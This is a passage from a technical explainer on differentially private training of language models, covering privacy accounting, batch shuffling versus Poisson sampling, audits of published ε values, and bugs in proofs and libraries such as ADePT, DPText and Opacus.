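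Gopi and colleagues estimate that if tighter accounting lowers ε from 2 to 1, a model can be trained for four times as many epochs within the original privacy budget.

Any remaining overestimate in the numerically computed ε comes mostly from assuming that the attacker sees every noisy gradient and that the dataset may be the worst possible one. Most real attackers see only the finished model. Ponomareva and colleagues expect better theory to show that models released only in their final form are more private than their ε suggests, but the proofs they cite for this case require convex and smooth training objectives, which language models don't have.

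### How the definition of neighbours changes the noise

An accountant's calculation depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined to differ. The example run needs σ = 1 under either addition and removal or blanking out. Under replacement, it would need σ of about 1.55 to keep the same ε, by the Gaussian approximation.

The effect of this choice depends on the sampling method. Some programs draw a random batch of fixed size instead of a Poisson sample. When the target example enters such a batch, it replaces another, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C even under addition and removal. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) proved in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* that fixed-size batches then need exactly twice the noise, so the example run would need σ = 2. With the noise unchanged, in one setting they consider realistic for DP-SGD,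 ε was about 1 with Poisson sampling and more than 10 with fixed-size batches.

*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) observed that some sampling methods fit more naturally with some definitions of neighboring datasets. Analysts usually pair Poisson sampling with the definition in which one record is added or removed, and fixed-size batches with the definition in which one record is replaced. Two papers can therefore both correctly report ε = 8 for different privacy guarantees.

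The general rule in Steinke's chapter converts an (ε, δ) guarantee for addition and removal into a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacement, but the resulting bound is loose. For example, a guarantee with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ becomes one with ε = 16 and δ = 0.003, which is far too large a δ for any sizeable dataset. A fair comparison of two papers requires running the sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps from each through the same accountant.

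Lebeda and colleagues also found a gap in the theory behind some popular accountants. These tools calculate ε from the worst pair of datasets for one step, on the assumption that the same pair is the worst over many steps. The paper gives a counterexample that uses Laplace noise, whereas DP-SGD uses normal noise. For normal noise, the paper identifies the worst pair for adding an example and the worst pair for removing one, so an accountant can calculate ε for both and report the larger value. Replacing one example with another is still harder to handle, and the paper's numerical accountant for that case did not generally beat Rényi accounting.

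In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) dispute a different part of the standard analysis, its omission of the division by batch size.

### Choosing δ

A training run doesn't have one (ε, δ) pair. It has a curve of them, and the example run satisfies all of these:

| ε | δ |
|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.83 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.90 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

An author could make ε look smaller by choosing a larger δ, so δ should follow a rule fixed in advance. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of privacy units. For a million units, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The δ of 10⁻⁵ in the example run would suit a dataset of about 35,000 units.

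DP-SGD's guarantee weakens gradually, because for any smaller δ there is a larger ε that still holds. The usual warning about δ, that a procedure could publish a whole record with that probability, therefore doesn't describe DP-SGD. The convention of using a very small δ is a precaution that has little downside, as the table shows.

Because δ depends on the size of the dataset, ε values from different datasets are often not comparable. For example, Gomez and colleagues note that normal noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than normal noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They propose reporting a Gaussian DP guarantee instead, which is a single value of μ and needs no δ. Unlike the approximation above, their method computes the whole curve with a numerical accountant, then finds the smallest μ whose guarantee the run never violates. For the example run, that μ would have to be at least 0.46,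 compared with 0.41 from the approximation. They found that a single μ describes the privacy of DP-SGD almost completely when σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is well below 2, so the full curve would be safer for a model like it.

### What runs leave out of the account

A privacy accountant counts only the steps that someone enters into it. Engineers usually enter just the final training run, but by then they have often used the private text in other ways, which the total leaves out.

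The tokenizer is easy to leave out of the privacy accounting. A program builds its vocabulary by finding frequent strings in a body of text, and if that text is private, an unusual surname or an internal project name can become a token. Anyone who downloads the model can read the vocabulary, and the noise added during training does not protect it. Engineers can use a tokenizer built from public text, or build one with a differentially private algorithm and add its privacy loss to the total.

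A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Publishing the last checkpoint, all of them, or their average adds no privacy loss beyond that of the training run, but picking the one that scores best on private text does, because it uses that text again. Holding some text back for scoring doesn't solve this, because the training guarantee doesn't cover the people who wrote it. Stopping early adds no privacy loss only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on private data.

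Hyperparameter searches are usually the largest omission from privacy accounting. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate and the clipping norm, and private training is sensitive to them, so engineers may train dozens of models before settling on one. Papernot and Steinke showed in 2022 that if the trial runs are not private, the chosen settings alone can reveal outliers in a small classifier's training data. If each trial uses DP-SGD, an accountant can include all the trials in the total. Ponomareva and colleagues calculated the privacy loss of 100 one-epoch trials on the million-example dataset above. A single trial has an ε of 0.59 by numerical accounting.

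| Way of accounting for about 100 trials | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi, as if every model were published | 4.95 | Highest cost |
| Numerical, as if every model were published | 4.62 | High cost |
| Noisy choice of the best model | 3.24 | May return a slightly worse model |
| Random number of trials, geometric | 2.76 | 39% chance of fewer than 50 trials |
| Random number of trials, Poisson | 2.63 | The number of trials is not fixed in advance |
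| Random number of trials, logarithmic | 2.42 | 60% chance of fewer than 50 trials |

The last three rows use a method by Papernot and Steinke. The program draws the number of trials at random, picks the settings for each trial at random from a list, trains every model privately and releases only the best. An observer sees one model instead of 100, and the random number of trials makes it possible to prove a much smaller privacy loss. With the Poisson version, the loss grows only with the logarithm of the expected number of trials. Ponomareva and colleagues judged that version the best for this case, though its advantage depends on numerical accounting for the single trial. If Rényi accounting is used for that trial instead, ε rises from 2.63 to 4.18.

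Including the privacy loss of a well-run search therefore multiplies ε by about four and a half in this example, a large increase but far less than the hundredfold increase from simple addition. The method requires the program to choose trials without looking at earlier results, so it doesn't cover the automated searches many engineers use, which pick each new setting based on previous results. The ordinary composition rules do cover these adaptive searches, but with the larger increases in ε shown in the first two rows. In 2023, tighter accounting for adaptive searches was an open problem.

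Tuning on similar public data or using default settings avoids spending any of the privacy budget on tuning. Where neither is possible, trials with smaller batches use less of the budget for the same number of epochs.

### What a complete privacy statement should report

In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differentially private systems, experts named nine kinds of information that a label should cover. They include the privacy parameters, the unit, the algorithm and its settings, measurements from actual attacks, and an explanation of what the numbers mean. Ponomareva and colleagues give a more specific list for machine learning, which asks for:

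- who has to be trusted with the raw data;
- which uses of the data the guarantee covers, and which it leaves out;
- what the guarantee treats as the output, such as the final model or every noisy gradient;
- the unit of privacy and the definition of neighbours;
- the type of accountant, its assumptions, and whether the training met them;
- the formal guarantee for the final run and, separately, for the tuning;
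- the code, where the authors can publish it.

If the training shuffled its batches while the accountant assumed sampling, they recommend also giving an ε that takes no credit for sampling.

For the example run, a good statement might read: "One training run is (1.83, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private with respect to adding or removing a single example. We used Poisson sampling with q = 0.01, a noise multiplier of 1, 1,000 steps and a numerical accountant. The guarantee covers every intermediate model but not the hyperparameter search or the tokenizer." Anyone with a privacy accountant can check the 1.83 from these settings.

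By this standard, *VaultGemma* does better than most. It states ε, δ, the 1,024-token unit, blanking out as the definition of neighbours, the sampling method, the accountant, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation. It also discloses that the tokenizer is non-private. It is weaker on tuning. To choose the training settings, the team trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio, and further models for different lengths of training. The paper does not say whether those runs used the same private text, or whether the ε of 2 includes them.

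## What goes wrong when batches are shuffled instead of sampled?

The ε of 1.83 for the example run holds only if the program uses Poisson sampling. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, usually once per epoch, and cuts it into batches of equal size. Engineers then give the settings to an accountant that assumes Poisson sampling and publish the ε it returns. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues described this practice as common but inaccurate. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most practical implementations still do it.

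*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains why engineers prefer shuffling. Poisson batches vary in size, but the compilers that prepare training code for specialised chips work best with arrays of a fixed shape. JAX, a Google software library, recompiles the program whenever the shape changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. Training on many chips at once requires a batch that divides evenly among them. Poisson sampling is also slow when the data does not fit in memory, because it fetches records from random places in the dataset at every step.

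### Why shuffling can leak more

Chua and colleagues use a simple case in which each example is a number between −1 and 1 that represents a clipped gradient. The target example is +1 and all others are −1. An observer who knows these values tries to find out whether the dataset contains the target or a blank, which counts as 0.

Suppose an epoch has four batches of three examples, where the target contributes +1, a blank in its place contributes 0, and every other example contributes −1. Without noise, the shuffled sums might be −3, −3, −1, −3 with the target and −3, −3, −2, −3 with the blank. Because each batch has exactly three places, the target or blank displaces a −1, and the sum that differs from the rest shows which batch it is in, which the random order was supposed to hide. Under Poisson sampling, adding the target to a batch doesn't displace another example, so the other examples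 carry no information about where it is.

Noise only partly hides the odd batch. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 shuffled batches and the noise multiplier is 0.5. Measured from the usual level, the odd batch's sum is centred on 2 with the target and on 1 with the blank, while the other 9,999 sums are centred on 0. A sum above 4 then occurs in about one epoch in 32,000 with the target, but only about one in a billion with the blank. It is therefore about 32,000 times as likely with the target, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 10.4.

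With Poisson sampling, the standard analysis assumes the observer can subtract the other examples' contributions, so a batch's sum centres on 1 if the batch contains the target and on 0 if not. A sum above 3 is as far from the target batch's centre as before, but noise alone now produces one somewhere among the 10,000 batches about once in 100,000 epochs. Such a sum is therefore only about four times as likely when the target is in the dataset, which corresponds to an ε of 1.4. Batches without the target exceed 3 often enough to help hide its presence, whereas under shuffling their sums centre too low to do so.

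### How large the gap is

By searching for the most revealing threshold, Chua and colleagues proved lower limits on the ε of shuffling. These are their results for one epoch of 10,000 batches with δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At a noise multiplier of 0.5, reading the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling added almost no privacy. But the same paper proves that when ε is large enough, Poisson sampling has a larger δ than shuffling or even a fixed order, because Poisson sampling can by chance use one example many times.

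Shuffling never makes the fixed-order guarantee worse, so engineers who have already shuffled can report the fixed-order ε. This is easy to calculate because E epochs leak as much as a single noisy sum with noise multiplier σ/√E. The example run has ten epochs of 100 steps with σ = 1, which gives an ε of about 17.9.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested one shuffled epoch with the same number of steps, noise multiplier and δ, and measured an ε of at least 4.01, compared with 0.73 for Poisson sampling. Nine more epochs can't reduce the leakage, so if the example run had shuffled its data, its true worst-case ε would be between 4 and 17.9, and the published 1.83 would be too low.

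Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the lower limits to several epochs. Some programs shuffle once and keep the order, which puts the target in the same position in every epoch. An observer can then average the matching sums across E epochs, which reduces the noise by a factor of √E. Four epochs with σ = 1 therefore leak at least as much as the single epoch with σ = 0.5 in the table, so ε is above 10.994. Poisson sampling with the same settings has an ε of about 0.1. Reshuffling before each epoch prevents this simple averaging, but by the paper's calculations it still needs significantly more noise than Poisson sampling at ε = 5.

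The extra noise can reduce accuracy. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, using a dataset of about 46 million records. With equal noise, shuffling and Poisson sampling performed about equally well. When each method received the noise its own analysis required, shuffling did worse at small ε and slightly better at large ε. This comparison favoured shuffling, because its noise was set at a lower limit and it may need more.

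### An audit of published settings

Annamalai and colleagues asked whether the gap affects settings that researchers had used. They collected 101 combinations of noise multiplier, steps per epoch and number of epochs from two papers published in 2022. One was about image classification and openly used shuffling. Li, Tramèr and colleagues wrote the other, about fine-tuning language models. They did not mention shuffling, but their code used a standard data loader that shuffles.

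For each combination, the auditors simulated the noisy sums ten million times, with and without a target, and calculated a lower limit on ε from how often an observer could tell the difference. About two thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the Poisson figure allows. The largest gap for each dataset was:

| Dataset | Task | σ | Epochs | Stated ε | Measured ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
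| MNLI | language | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |
| Persona-Chat | language | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |
| QNLI | language | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| SST-2 | language | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| Places-365 | images | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | images | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |

The language settings have the largest gaps, probably because they use small noise multipliers to keep the models useful. For MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the ε of 12.73 is only a lower limit. The fixed-order calculation gives an upper limit of about 87 at the auditors' δ of 10⁻⁵.

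These tests used no language models. The auditors replaced gradients with the +1 and −1 from the simple case, which is equivalent to assuming an observer who sees every noisy sum and chooses the gradient of every example in the dataset. Real gradients don't all oppose the gradient of one target example, and a model trained on gradients that did would be useless.

To see how much depends on the observer's power, Annamalai and colleagues also trained small image classifiers on photographs of clothing, in shuffled batches of 100 and with a stated ε of 1. All three of their observers saw every update:

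| Gradients the observer could set | Measured ε |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4.06 |
| The target's and one other in each batch | 3.55 |
| Only the target's | below 1 |

The second observer did almost as well as the first, because one opposing gradient per batch is enough to identify the batches without the target. The third had to work with ordinary gradients and could not show any violation. With batches of 1,000, the second observer's figure fell to 0.96, although the auditors suspect their test is weaker for large batches.

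The audit therefore does little to show that an outsider could extract more text from a model trained on shuffled data. It is still very good evidence against the published ε values, because those have to hold even when an observer controls all the other examples. Anyone who argues that realistic attackers are weaker would need to state and prove a different guarantee.

Some programs don't even shuffle fully. When a dataset is too large for memory, a data loader may mix only the records in a small buffer, so a record near the start of the file ends up in an early batch. In a test with 10,000 records and a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.09 with full shuffling and 0.29 when the program shuffled 1,000 records at a time. Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so neighbouring records stay together, which raised the measured ε to 1.00.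 They found this order of operations in 290 public code files, 2.6% of those they compared, all for training without privacy.

### Have tighter bounds narrowed the gap?

A tighter analysis could lower the upper limits on ε for shuffling, such as the 17.9 for the example run, but not to the Poisson figures in the settings above, because the lower limits already exceed those. Chua and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that their example of one +1 among many −1s is the worst case. A proof would let a privacy accountant compute the exact ε for shuffling. The audit results are consistent with the conjecture, since they approached the paper's lower limits but never exceeded them.

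The conjecture is still open. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, September 2026) describes tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem. Older theorems on "amplification by shuffling" were made for a different system, in which people add noise to their own data before a server mixes the reports. When Chua and colleagues applied these theorems to DP-SGD, the results were often no better than the fixed-order figure.

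Ertan and van Dijk recently proved that for one shuffled epoch of M batches, a noise multiplier below 1/√(2 ln M) always allows a fairly successful attack. For 10,000 batches the threshold is 0.23, and below it a worst-case observer can keep the rates of false alarms and missed targets both to about 27% or less, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, and a similar limit applies to Poisson sampling. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is well above the threshold, but exceeding it does not establish any particular ε.

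Since 2024, progress has come mainly from replacing shuffling with methods that are nearly as convenient and easier to analyse.

### Poisson batches with a fixed size

The most direct remedy is to use Poisson sampling and then make every batch the same size. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes how to do this:

1. Choose a maximum batch size B somewhat above the expected size.
2. Let each example draw in advance the list of batches it will join.
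3. Group the examples by batch, using many computers in parallel.
4. Fill any unused places with dummy examples of weight zero.
5. If a batch has more than B examples, keep a random B of them.

The chips then process batches of one fixed shape, and training can read them sequentially. Dropping examples changes the sampling slightly, so the accountant adds T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ, where T is the number of steps and Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds B.

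This correction requires little padding when batches are large. VaultGemma's expected batch size is 517,989, and the actual size has a standard deviation of about 720. Leaving room for 9.5 standard deviations requires about 6,800 extra places, or 1.3% of the batch, and keeps the added term to around a hundred-thousandth of δ. VaultGemma's training used this kind of sampling, and padding made up less than 2% of its batches. For an expected batch of 1,000, the same margin of safety would require about a third more places.

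*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) and *Counting on Dummies* (2026) address the privacy accounting for truncated batches. Chua and colleagues expected a tighter correction to have little practical benefit, at most allowing a slightly smaller maximum batch size B.

Poisson sampling also leaves about 37% of examples unused after one epoch's worth of steps. In the advertising experiments, this seemed to hurt ordinary training but made no visible difference to private training.

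### Using each example a fixed number of times

Balls-and-bins sampling keeps the main attraction of shuffling: every example appears once per epoch. It assigns each example independently to a random batch, like a ball thrown into one of many bins. The batches vary in size and need padding, but the target no longer takes another example's place. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, found that models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same noise, and that privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson sampling in practical settings.

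The more general version, random allocation, places each example in exactly k of the T steps. Dong and Özgür (2026) argue in *Less Random, More Private* that this is better than Poisson sampling because Poisson sampling uses some examples far more often than others. In the example run, Poisson sampling uses each example ten times on average, but it uses about one in 300 at least 20 times, and heavy use increases the privacy loss. The paper proves that random allocation is the best scheme in the limits of very low and very high noise, among schemes that assign each example's steps independently of the other examples. For noise levels between these limits, the paper relies on computation. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling, with the advantage at low noise levels.

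The earlier *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) found a less favourable result for DP-SGD, with Poisson sampling substantially better than balls-and-bins at larger ε. But balls-and-bins forces one use of each example into each epoch, while Dong and Özgür let an example's k steps fall anywhere in the run. They argue that forcing the uses into separate blocks weakens privacy.

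Random allocation needs its own privacy accountant because it always uses the target example. Over one epoch of 100 steps, Poisson sampling leaves the target unused in 37% of runs, so no output can be very strong evidence that the target was absent from the data. Such evidence can be stronger under random allocation. Che and Xu proved that this difference makes it unsound to use Poisson figures in a numerical accountant for random allocation. Some Rényi figures can still be used, but Che and Xu's exact result covers only one of the two directions that a full guarantee needs.

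Suitable accountants now exist. Dong and Özgür's program simulates many training runs to estimate δ and then verifies the result statistically. Feldman and Shenfeld developed a method that doesn't use simulation, and *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) reports that its limits for DP-SGD almost exactly match simulated ones. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) covers ways to speed up such calculations.

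van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derived a formula for a single epoch that needs no special software. It is convenient but loose. With σ = 1 and about 1.14 million batches, it limits an observer's advantage over guessing to 0.01, while the exact value is about 0.0005.

None of these results can be applied to ordinary shuffling, even though researchers often study random allocation as a stand-in for it. Van Dijk and Ertan give a counterexample with two batches and σ = 1. They compared the outputs with and without the target using the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the two are indistinguishable. The divergence was 0.86 for the worst case of random allocation and 1.59 for the shuffled case of one +1 among −1s. An accountant built for random allocation would therefore understate the privacy loss from shuffling.

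### Noise that partly cancels

Another family of methods, based on matrix factorisation and including DP-FTRL, can work without random batches. DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step, so the total noise in the parameters keeps growing. Matrix factorisation methods correlate the noise across steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. They choose the correlations by factorising a matrix that describes how gradients add up during training.

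A simple version subtracts half of the previous step's noise. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are independent draws, step t adds z_t − ½z_(t−1). Over many steps, the total noise is about half as large as with independent noise. However, an observer who sees every step can partly undo the cancellation and find traces of one example in several later outputs. To protect an example used once, the draws must be about 15% larger, which still leaves the total noise 42% lower at the same level of privacy.

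This calculation does not depend on how the program forms batches, so engineers can read the data in a fixed order as long as they limit how often each example appears and keep its appearances far apart. Google's Gboard system spaces each phone's contributions evenly for the same purpose. Reshuffling before each epoch would undermine this spacing, because an example could come last in one epoch and first in the next.

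A fixed order gives up the protection of random sampling, which is most valuable when ε is small. Chua and colleagues suggested in 2024 that DP-FTRL might be better than shuffled DP-SGD in cases where researchers had reported the opposite, because those comparisons calculated the privacy of shuffled batches as if they had been Poisson sampled.

Correlated noise can also be combined with random batches. In tests reported in *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, balls-and-bins sampling gave better results with correlated noise than an earlier Poisson-based method did at every ε up to 16. *DP-λCGD* (2026), which sets the strength of the correlation with a single number λ, found that random batches change the best λ. With balls-and-bins sampling, it was smaller than the value that minimises the error in the accumulated gradients.

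## Which mistakes in proofs and code have broken the guarantee?

Code that shuffles its data doesn't match the proof, though the proof may be sound. Sometimes the proof is wrong, and even code that follows it exactly leaks more than the stated ε allows.

ADePT, a text-rewriting system that researchers at Amazon Alexa published in 2021, had a faulty proof. It uses local differential privacy, in which each person's sentence receives its noise before anyone else sees it. The sentence has no larger dataset to hide in, so any two sentences count as neighbours. The system works in four steps:

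1. An encoder network converts the sentence into a vector of n numbers.
2. The program clips the vector to a Euclidean (straight-line) length of at most C.
3. It adds independent Laplace noise to each number.
4. A decoder network converts the noisy vector back into a sentence.

DP-SGD also clips by Euclidean length, which works because it adds Gaussian noise, whose privacy guarantee depends on Euclidean distance. The guarantee for Laplace noise depends instead on the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. ADePT's proof used 2C as the largest possible value of that sum, but 2C is the largest Euclidean distance between two clipped vectors.

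Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, disproved the claim with two vectors, (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Each has a Euclidean length of 0.94C, so clipping changes neither. They differ by 4C/3 in each coordinate, or 2.67C in total, but the noise was sized for a total difference of 2C. The true ε for this pair is therefore a third higher than stated.

The error grows with the number of dimensions, n. The sum of absolute differences can be √n times the Euclidean distance, so the true sensitivity is 2C√n and the true ε is √n times the stated one. Habernal considered encoders with 32 to 1,024 dimensions typical. For these, the sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the claimed figure, so a stated ε of 1 could mean a true ε as high as 32.

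Ordinary sentences would also have exceeded the proof's limit on distance. Habernal simulated 10,000 encoder outputs and measured the distances between them after clipping. With 32 dimensions and values spread evenly between −C and C, almost every pair exceeded the limit.

He suggested either clipping by the sum of absolute values or keeping the Euclidean clipping and adding √n times as much noise. Both repairs make the rewritten text less useful. For example, if a vector's length is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, clipping by the sum of absolute values can leave it 32 times shorter than Euclidean clipping would, with the same noise. Igamberdiev and Habernal's later system, DP-BART (2023), limits each coordinate separately and adds Gaussian noise scaled to the largest possible Euclidean distance between two clipped vectors. That distance also grows with √n, so they pruned the model's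 internal representation to reduce the noise.

### Noise with the wrong distribution

In 2022 Habernal showed that DPText, a method for learning private text representations that several papers had used, was not differentially private either. The problem came from the reparametrization trick. A network can't pass gradients back through a random draw, so the trick draws a plain random number u first and computes the noise from it with a fixed formula. For Laplace noise of scale b, the formula is

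noise = −b · sign(u) · ln(1 − 2|u|), with u uniform between −½ and ½.

The trick does not weaken privacy if the result still has the Laplace distribution, which requires u to cover the whole range. If a program drew u only from the positive half, the noise would never be negative. An output between two sentences' true values could then come only from the sentence with the lower value. Seeing that output would rule out the other sentence, so no finite ε would hold, however large b was.

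### A divisor that reveals the size of the dataset

DP-SGD divides each noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. Chua and colleagues treat this division as part of the learning rate and analyse only the sum, as most privacy proofs do. This is valid if the divisor is a fixed public number. But Cebere and colleagues found that Opacus, Meta's PyTorch library for private training, calculates the divisor from the length of the private dataset. That length is also private when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing an example.

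The sample code in Meta AI's launch announcement for Opacus already passed in the dataset's length. Cebere reported the resulting leak as issue 571 on the project's issue tracker more than two years before the 2026 audit, which found it still unpatched.

If one dataset has N examples and another has N + 1, and each example is sampled with probability q, the divisors are Nq and (N + 1)q. The noise in the averaged gradient then has standard deviation σC/(Nq) for the first dataset and σC/((N + 1)q) for the second, a difference of a factor of 1 + 1/N. An observer can try to tell the datasets apart by measuring the spread of the noise, without looking for the target's gradient.

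Each model parameter supplies one noise draw. If two normal distributions have the same centre and their standard deviations differ by a factor of 1 + r, the average privacy loss per draw (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

((1 + r)² − 1)/2 − ln(1 + r) ≈ r².

Here r = 1/N, so n parameters give a divergence of about n/N² per step, and T steps give about nT/N².

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that engineers train while leaving the main model unchanged. If an adapter has 600,000 parameters and the dataset has 1,000 texts, adding one text changes the noise scale by 0.1%. An observer can measure the scale from one step's 600,000 draws with a standard error of 0.091%, so the change is only 1.1 standard errors after one step. After 100 steps it is 11 standard errors, and the observer is almost certain to tell correctly whether the dataset includes the added text.

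The last column below gives the chance of a correct guess between the two datasets, where 50% is pure guessing:

| Training run | Texts or sequences (N) | Parameters (n) | Steps (T) | Total divergence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, small dataset | 1,000 | 600,000 | 100 | 60 | over 99.99% |
| Adapter, larger dataset | 50,000 | 600,000 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Whole model, same dataset | 50,000 | 7 billion | 1,000 | 2,800 | effectively 100% |
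| Pretraining | 12.7 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.0000006 | 50.02% |

A dataset hides the difference only if its size N is much greater than √(nT). For the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, √(nT) is about 2.6 million, which is larger than most fine-tuning datasets. The pretraining row uses roughly VaultGemma's dimensions, but VaultGemma's own guarantee avoids the problem because it is defined by blanking out a sequence instead of removing it.

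These figures assume an observer who sees every update and can separate the noise from the gradients. Separating them would be hard in a real model, but the guarantee must also cover cases where it is easy, such as when all the gradients point in one known direction and the other n − 1 coordinates of each update contain only noise.

### The versions of Opacus

Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences of this division in their 2026 re-analysis and traced how Opacus handled it over time. With Poisson sampling and default settings, the versions differ as follows:

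| Opacus version | Divisor | Effect of adding one example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.13 | Actual batch size | Changes the divisor whenever the example is in the batch |
| 0.14–0.15 | Nq | Always changes the noise scale by a factor of 1 + 1/N |
| 1.0–1.5.4 | Nq rounded down, called K | Usually none, otherwise a factor of 1 + 1/K |

Rounding makes the leak rarer but much larger. When an added example changes the rounded divisor, it changes it by about 1/K of its value instead of 1/N, where K is the batch size and N is the dataset size. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sampling rate q is 0.005 and the dataset grows from 140,199 to 140,200 examples. The expected batch size rises from 700.995 to 701, so the divisor, which is rounded down, goes from 700 to 701. For a model with 26,010 parameters, the divergence is then about 0.05 per step and 10.6 over 200 steps. Without rounding, it would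 be 40,000 times smaller.

At this sampling rate, adding an example changes the rounded divisor at only one dataset size in 200. At the other sizes, the standard guarantee holds for that addition. But to rely on this, an engineer would have to check the exact size of the private dataset, and a guarantee that depends on that check is different from the one the accountant computes.

Dividing the noisy sum by the actual batch size can reveal that size. If the model has enough parameters, an observer can work out the batch size from the spread of the noise, then multiply the update by it to recover the noisy sum. Knowing the batch size gives the observer the same advantage as with fixed-size batches, which need twice the noise.

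### How serious the normalisation error is

Wang and colleagues audited the training steps of four private image-learning methods and found that all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. They ran each test 10,000 times, but on datasets of only four and five images. With so few images, the noise scale changes by a quarter, which is easy to detect in a model with more than 20,000 parameters. For three of the methods, the auditors rebuilt the code with Opacus 0.15 because the versions originally used did not match the published algorithms. The audits confirm the error but provide little evidence about training on realistic amounts of data.

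For larger datasets the paper relies on theoretical bounds. On a full set of 60,000 images, these still show a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed for three of the four methods. The leak can still be small in absolute terms. By the formula above, someone observing one step of the largest models, which have about 1.5 million parameters, would guess correctly from the noise scale 50.6% of the time. The leak accumulates over a full run.

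Earlier tests of Opacus had suggested that only small datasets were affected. Cebere measured an ε of about 2.5 on one small dataset where the accountant reported about 1.2, but the accountant's figure was accurate on large datasets. Those tests used outputs with few dimensions. Since the divergence grows with the number of dimensions, n, the tests provide little evidence about a language model with billions of parameters.

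The noise scale reveals only the exact number of training examples. An observer could use that number to tell whether a particular person was in the data only if they already knew how many other people were in it, as the worst-case analysis assumes. Many papers report the exact number anyway, which breaks an add-or-remove guarantee in the same way.

Engineers can easily fix this leak by dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the private data, or by leaving the sum undivided and adjusting the learning rate, which Opacus allows. Cebere and colleagues recommend asking the user for the dataset's size, or releasing a noisy estimate of it and counting that release against the privacy budget. The leak also disappears if neighbouring datasets are defined to have equal size, as when one example is replaced by another or blanked out. Blanking out requires no extra noise.

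### Code that adds too little noise

A program can satisfy the definition of differential privacy on paper and still add far too little noise when it runs. The simplest such mistake is to clip the averaged gradient instead of each example's gradient. With a batch of 1,000, this makes the usual noise 2,000 times too small.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found a related mistake in the code for Backpropagation Clipping, a method that clips signals inside the network as it computes gradients. The code averaged the errors over each batch, which divided each example's signal by the batch size before clipping. It then clipped this reduced signal to the full limit, so one example could still contribute up to that limit. But the programmers had also divided the sensitivity by the batch size, which made the noise 4,096 times too small with batches of 4,096.

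One training method added too little noise, so its stated ε of 0.21 was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 small models, half of them on data with one added, mislabelled digit, and showed that the true ε was at least 2.79. Before the correction, the method had seemed to beat the best earlier results by a factor of 30. With the right amount of noise, it was much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes.

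Splitting a batch over several devices, or processing it in parts, creates more chances to get the scale wrong. Independent noise adds up by its square root, so 64 parts that each add noise of standard deviation s produce a total of 8s:

| Noise added by each of 64 parts | Total noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σC | 8σC | Private, but eight times too noisy |
| σC/8 | σC | Correct |
| σC/64 | σC/8 | Eight times too little noise |

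Someone who thinks of noise as a quantity to divide equally could easily make the mistake in the last row. In the example run, where σ should be 1, this mistake would mean that each appearance of a text could shift the noisy sum by eight standard deviations, so an observer could almost always tell whether the text was in the data.

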